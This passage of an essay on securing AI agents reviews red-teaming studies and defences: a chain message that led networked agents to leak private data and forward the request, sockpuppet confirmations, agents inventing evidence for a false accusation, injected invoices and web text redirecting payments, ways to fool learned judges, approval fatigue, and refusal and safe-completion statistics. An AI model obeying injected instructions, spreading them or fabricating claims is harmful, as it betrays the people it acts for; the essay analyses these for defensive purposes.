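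Networks of agents create further problems because one agent can treat another's mistake as evidence. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how researchers attacked a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted messages, traded goods and arranged meetings. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5.

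In one attack, an agent received a single message with a request to disclose private data and pass the request on. The message spread to all six agents in the test group, and each complied. It circulated for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

Those limits contained the cost by restricting the number of actions, but they did not restrict what the agents could send, and every agent had already given away the data. A data-flow rule that kept private wallet data in the principal's account could have blocked the first disclosure.

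Another attack used accomplices, as in SEA. The attacker controlled three accounts with official-sounding names, and each told the victim agent that the other two could confirm the story. Many agents sought confirmation, received it from the attacker's accounts and disclosed private information. Others refused, arguing that agreement between several accounts was not proof. Boots found that a similar cue had little effect. Adding more publishers of the same unsupported claim raised Qwen3-4B's acceptance rate only from 75.0% to 78.3%, but the model accepted the claim so often from one publisher that the rate had limited room to rise.

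The platform's reputation system did not prevent manipulation either. The researchers got one agent to post a false accusation about another and nudged a few more to support it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of these agents invented further evidence, and one that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. When ratings depend on other agents' opinions, an innocent counterparty's rating can therefore fall while the attacker's stays intact.

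Some agents became more cautious over time without specific instructions. One wrote a popular post about privacy, and other agents later used the post's language when refusing attacks that had worked before. This suggests shared warnings can improve judgement, although the false accusation spread in much the same way.

Microsoft Research tested agents' judgement on a platform that already had some limits, including delays between posts and restrictions on tool use. The study describes individual attacks but does not report success rates, so it shows that these failures can happen on a working network but not how common they are. It also did not compare the same attacks with and without the limits, so it does not show how much harm the limits prevented.

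## Where limits on actions fail and judgement is still needed

An agent can stay within every limit and still cause harm. For example, a customer can report an intact £15 mug as broken and get a refund that the shop's rules allow. The shop accepted such losses when it chose to pay small claims without proof, because inspecting every mug would cost more than the fraud. The £40 yearly limit caps these losses but doesn't prevent them.

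Limiting one kind of payment may also shift the losses to another. In Anthropic's office shop, discounts fell after the company added a supervising model, but refunds and store credits rose. A shop that caps refunds should therefore count credits, vouchers and free replacements towards the same cap.

### False information passed to the principal

Limits on actions give little protection when the harm comes from what the agent tells its user. Suppose a shop owner uses an agent that can read and summarise suppliers' emails but can't pay anyone. A thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox writes that the supplier has changed banks. Without exceeding its permissions, the agent includes the new account number in its summary, and the owner sends the next payment to the thief.

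The owner can reduce the risk by having the summary show where each fact came from, and by phoning suppliers before changing their bank details. But an agent that passes on every claim with the same confidence leaves the owner to do all the checking.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a partial remedy in which a language model writes a small program to check incoming data before the agent uses it. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the revenue column of the right table and ignore all other text on the page. This would keep an injected sentence out of the answer, but it wouldn't help if the table's data were false.

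### Rules that are too tight or too loose

A single rule can block honest requests and allow harmful ones. Xiang and colleagues show this with CaMeL's rule for bank transfers on the AgentDojo benchmark. The rule permits a transfer only if the recipient comes from the user's request and is allowed to see all the payment details.

The rule is too strict when a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. The software blocks the payment because the account number is in the invoice, not in the user's request.

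A rule that restricts who receives a payment, but not where the amount came from, is too loose when a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a particular shop. The user has named Joe but not the price, so the agent looks up the price online. An attacker who has planted text on a web page could make the agent send Joe far too much, and the rule would still allow the payment.

The obvious fixes create new problems. If the rule accepted account numbers from invoices, a forged invoice could redirect the payment. If the amount also had to come from the user, the agent could no longer look up the price of the flowers and pay it. A £50 cap would limit the overpayment, but rent would need a different cap, and someone would have to choose both.

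### Tasks that outgrow their rules

Some tasks require permissions that nobody could have listed at the start. In another example from Xiang and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and to fix it. The agent is allowed to read the code and run tests. It then finds that the crash happens only on the live system and that the evidence is in an error log it has no permission to open. Until it reads the log, it can't know which other files it will need.

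If the rules stay fixed, the agent can't finish the job. The developer could grant broad access at the start, but that gives up least privilege. The remaining option is to let the agent's permissions grow as it learns more. What the agent reads then affects what it is allowed to do, so an attacker who can write to the log may gain more access.

A plan can include alternatives for problems its author foresees, as CaMeL's programs do. But in debugging, each attempted repair can reveal a different fault, so a plan can't cover every possibility.

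Published tests probably understate this problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions midway. An agent that failed all six could still complete 94% of the tasks.

### Approvals that nobody reads

When the rules don't settle a case, the software can ask a person, but this works only if the person reads the request. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent security prompts begin to approve them without much thought. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents can overload human oversight faster than people can intervene.

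Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent has to ask for human approval. Their "human-in-the-loop load" is the total number of approvals needed across all completed tasks. They also measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than a given number of approvals. With no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed more than twice the share of AgentDojo tasks that the undefended agent did.

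Approval counts improved similarly. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the undefended agent had to ask before every consequential action and needed an average of 48.2 approvals per benchmark run. Adding data labels and policies reduced this to 32.4 without reducing the number of tasks completed. FIDES needed 18.8, and Prudentia needed about 17. The gap was wider with o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks.

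Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites. The undefended agent needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia needed none, and no attack diverted it. However, the tasks suited Prudentia because an agent can upvote a post without reading its text.

Fewer approval requests should leave people more time for each one, but the experiments didn't test whether anyone would read them. The counts also leave out requests made during failed tasks, in which agents often kept trying actions that the policy blocked. A real user would have to deal with those requests too.

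Some ways of reducing the number of approvals also make each one riskier. When Prudentia asks the user to vouch for an email that contains ten jobs, a user who approves it without reading allows all ten at once. With separate requests, the user would have ten chances to notice something wrong.

### The case for a learned judge

Xiang and colleagues argue that some security decisions depend too much on context for fixed rules, and that developers should use a language model or another learned model for them. Suppose a user asks an agent to chart last week's sales. The billing service returns a message that the web address the agent used no longer works, and the agent proposes switching to a newer one. Ordinary software can check whether the new address is on an approved list. If it isn't, such software can't easily determine whether the address serves the user's request or introduces a risky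 source of data.

Xiang and colleagues accept that an attacker can fool the judge as well as the agent when the judge reads the attacker's text. They say two earlier defences, Progent and AgentArmor, have this weakness because they show a language model unfiltered material from outside.

The proposed solution is to limit what the judge can see and decide. The judge would receive a structured record of the task, the steps taken so far and the proposed change, but would never read the web page or email itself. It would decide only whether the change was justified. In one version, a model first predicts whether a source should contain instructions, as a software library's "get started" page probably should. If the model expects none, the system rejects any instruction that the agent later finds there.

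This answers only part of the objection. The attacker can no longer send the judge a long, persuasive message but can still influence what goes into the record. Suppose a developer asks an agent to investigate a bug report that includes instructions to download and run a script to reproduce the bug. The record would show a relevant step from a source that normally contains instructions, but not that the script steals passwords. Removing the original text may also remove clues that would have helped the judge detect the attack.

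Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that cases like this may need a person's decision or a company rule, such as a ban on running untrusted code without approval. They also concede that their design cannot guarantee complete security because it relies on a learned judge. They aim to defeat simple attacks and make successful ones take more effort, but they have not tested the design.

A principal can limit the damage from a bad decision by setting an outer boundary that the judge can't change. In the debugging example, the judge might be able to grant access to more logs and source files, but never to customer data or the internet. An attacker who fooled the judge would gain some access, but no more than the developer had decided to risk.

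### Requests whose harm depends on purpose

Requests are hardest to handle when the same action can be useful or harmful depending on why someone wants it. A network administrator might ask an AI model for code that exploits a known software flaw, to check that a repair has worked. A criminal could ask for the same code in the same words. The company that offers the model doesn't know the user, and it can't take the code back once the user has it.

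OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how much the response depended on wording, using a question about igniting fireworks that could come from someone preparing a display or someone building explosives. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to one version but refused another that requested the same details in a more suspicious way.

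With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to safe-completions, a method that focuses on the safety of the answer instead of the user's intent. Under this policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make harmful action materially easier. The model can answer in full, give general information without operational detail, or decline and suggest a safer alternative.

During training, other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), and the reward is

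reward = h × s

A detailed but risky answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.18, while a more general answer with scores of 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to leave out dangerous details even if the user seems honest. Useful alternatives also count towards helpfulness, so a considerate refusal that offers them gets a higher reward than a blunt one.

Intent still matters in one case, when the user states a harmful goal. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

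Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. However, GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence about safe-completions, because its two models differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe-completions was safer on ambiguous prompts than the model trained to refuse, and about as safe on malicious ones overall, although it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found its answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's more helpful 30%. On this evidence, the method improved helpfulness much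 more than safety.

The new method also seems to make failures less serious, much as a cap does. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Again, the two models also differed in other ways.

Limits on actions can keep details from honest users who need them. GPT-5 withheld the technical figures from a fireworks technician and recommended the manufacturer's data sheet instead.

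Later models still respond inconsistently to ambiguous requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each presented with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose, and worded each ambiguous request in five ways. On average, a model answered all five versions safely for only 53% of the tasks. For another 25%, some answers were safe and others were not, so an attacker could sometimes succeed by rewording the request.

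Answering in general terms was not a reliable safeguard either. When models gave a general answer but stayed on the risky topic, 58% of their answers were unsafe, compared with 19% when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. Direct answers to the original request were unsafe 52% of the time. The models may have answered directly when a request was less dangerous, so this lower rate doesn't show that adding detail makes an answer safer.

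Models sometimes answered unsafely despite noticing the risk. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely and asked how one should respond to them. GPT-5.4 often replied that it should limit its answer or refuse.

The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.4 generated the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. On ambiguous prompts, Claude's harm ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.56 points between human raters.

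Safe-completions still rely on the model's judgement, because no outside software enforces the limit. But the model can assess its whole answer, whereas it can only guess at a stranger's plans.

### Wider access after an identity check

Restricting answers equally for everyone hinders legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many people who defend computer systems faced high refusal rates across leading AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some restrictions for users who pass an identity check.

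OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to the same request can depend on the user's level of access. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw and offered defensive help, such as a tool to find affected software. For verified defenders, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but still declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group under stronger checks, built a tool to run the exploit against a live website and tried it on a local test system.

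In August 2026 OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* announced two new levels of access. Axios reported that Daybreak Blue removed system-level cybersecurity restrictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red provided a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Refusing everyone would block useful security work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and reported it to Google.

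An identity check shows who someone is, but not what they will do with the model. A qualified security tester could attack a former employer, and a thief could steal an approved user's account. The check mainly makes misuse riskier, because the company knows whose account to investigate and close. OpenAI still judges the applicant's intended use, but it does so during the application, when it can ask for supporting information, instead of relying on a single message.

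Companies can combine identity checks with limits on what an approved user's agent may do. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-6 Cyber only to a small number of approved customers, because malicious users could use it to make cyberattacks much worse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This limit depends on the model's training rather than an outside permission check, so the model could exceed the scope even if the user is honest.

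Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. Some activities, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose, are forbidden at every level.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities and responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
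| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system's security | Organisations | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | None |

The checks make access harder for honest applicants. Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. They can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without recognised industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Even after approval, the safeguards may still block permitted tasks.

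With an identity check, most applicants don't have to prove themselves again for every request. But it excludes honest people who lack the right documents, which a well-funded attacker may be able to get.

### Letting suspicion tighten limits but not loosen them

A principal can use intent screening without relying on it to prevent large losses. One way is to tighten a limit when the other party seems suspicious, but never loosen it because they seem trustworthy. If the screening is fooled, the principal is then no worse off than with the ordinary limit alone.

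Suppose 10,000 customers report breakages, and 100 of them are fraudsters who would each take the full £40 a year. The ordinary limit keeps the loss to £4,000. The shop could also require anyone its judge flags to send back the broken item. If that requirement stops the fraudsters who are flagged, the strong judge from the earlier examples would reduce the loss to £200, but 99 honest customers would also have to post a broken mug.

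If each unnecessary return costs £3 in postage and trouble, the strong judge saves £3,800 in fraud at a cost of £297 to honest customers. An average human judge would save £1,880 but cost 3,861 honest customers £11,583 in total, so a poor judge can do more harm than good even when suspicion can only tighten a limit.

Trust is more dangerous when it can raise a limit. If the shop allowed £500 a year to customers who seemed honest, 100 fraudsters who learned to fool the judge could take £50,000 a year. Identity programmes loosen limits using evidence that someone can check outside the conversation, such as a passport or a business register. Someone still has to check that evidence properly. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom shopkeeper gave away its stock after receiving forged company documents.

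### Using suspicion to trigger checks and order reviews

Suspicion can also trigger a check instead of a refusal. If a refund request looked suspicious, a shop could text the phone number on the customer's account before sending the money. This would delay most honest customers by only a few minutes, but someone who had lost their phone would need another way to confirm the request.

A judge can also decide which cases a person sees first. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent and an employee has time to review 200. Reviewing 200 at random would catch about two frauds. The strong judge flags 194 claims, so the employee could review all of them and catch 95 frauds. The average human judge flags 3,908 claims, and reviewing 200 of those at random would still catch about two.

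Honest customers who look suspicious would wait longer, and the same people might wait every time. The shop could set a deadline after which the software processes any unreviewed claim under the ordinary limits. Fraudsters could then flood the review queue and wait for the deadline, but the limits would still cap what they could take.

### Comparing combined and single defences

In experiments by Kolluri and colleagues, combining human approval with data policies required about a third fewer approvals than human approval alone, without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers assumed that people never approved a harmful action, so the experiments can't show whether the combination would also stop more attacks.

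Alhindi's experiment on least privilege does allow that comparison, because Alhindi ran the attacks both with GPT-4o mini choosing the actions and with a script in its place. Combining the results gives these attack success rates.

| Who chose the actions | All tools available | Only the tools the task required |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's script | More than 99% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 7% |

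The model alone stopped about half of the attacks, the restrictions alone stopped nearly three-quarters, and the two together stopped 93%. If the two defences had failed independently, about 13% of attacks would have succeeded instead of 7%.

GPT-4o mini did not screen anyone for intent, and some attacks may have failed because the model was too weak to carry them out. The restrictions were also unusually precise. Stopping the attacks that got past both defences would require either a rule about who may receive the money or a model that recognised the request as an attack.
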